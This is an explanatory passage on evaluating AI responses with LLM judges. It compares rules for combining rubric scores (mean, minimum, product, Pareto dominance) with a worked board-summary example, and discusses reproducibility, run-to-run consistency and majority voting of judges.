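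Even without hard constraints, the ranking of responses can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose a judge scores two board summaries for tone, clarity and emphasis on next steps. Summary A gets 1, 0.9 and 0.2, and summary B gets 0.6 on all three. A ranks higher if the scores are averaged, 0.7 to 0.6, but B ranks higher if each summary is graded by its lowest score.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
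|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.22 | B |
| Number of scores of at least 0.5 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Number of scores of at least 0.7 | 2 | 0 | A |

Unlike the minimum, the mean lets strengths make up for a weakness. Zhao and colleagues use the minimum for their overall score because they count a response that completely violates one constraint as a failure, however well it does on the others. The drawback is that the minimum ignores every score but the lowest, so it would rank B above a summary that scored 1, 1 and 0.59.

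Choosing a rule therefore expresses a preference. A secretary who plans to edit the summary might want A, which only needs a better account of the next steps, while one who will send it straight to the board might want B. Weights can express some of this, but somebody still has to choose them. If tone and clarity have equal weight, A has the higher weighted mean until emphasis on next steps carries more than about 47 per cent of the total weight.

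Averaging also requires the scores to share a common scale. A more generous judge might give B 0.75 on each requirement and leave A's scores unchanged. B would then have the higher mean, even though both judges would rank the two summaries in the same order on every requirement.

To avoid choosing weights, Wen and colleagues rank one response above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. This rule, called Pareto dominance, is hard to dispute, but it often gives no answer because it cannot rank two responses when each meets a constraint that the other misses.

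Su and colleagues, who built the verifier NSVIF, plan to move from constraint satisfaction to constraint optimisation, partly because an instruction may be impossible to satisfy in full. They say the challenge is choosing automatically what to maximise. A solver can find the highest total once it has the weights and the rule for combining scores, but instructions rarely state either.

### What "verifiable" means with a judge

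A judge's verdict can still be verifiable in a weaker sense. If an evaluator publishes the rubric, the judge's exact version and settings, the weights and the rule for combining scores, other people can repeat the grading. They can also see which question a response failed and argue that the question was bad, which is much harder with a single number from a reward model.

A judge may grade the same text differently on different runs. In Han and Kim's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with its temperature at 0 almost always agreed with itself, while GPT-6 Luna's disagreement between runs reached 0.246 on the news summaries. A majority vote can help. Wen and colleagues found that five votes raised one judge's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, and that more than seven brought no further gain. A judge can also repeat the same mistake on every run, so consistent grades are not evidence that it agrees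 with readers.

Others can test whether a summary passes these four questions according to this version of the model, but saying that the summary has a suitable tone claims more than that. Since a verdict holds only for the judge that gave it, the company should keep a set of summaries that directors have graded, and run each new judge on them before comparing its scores with the old ones.
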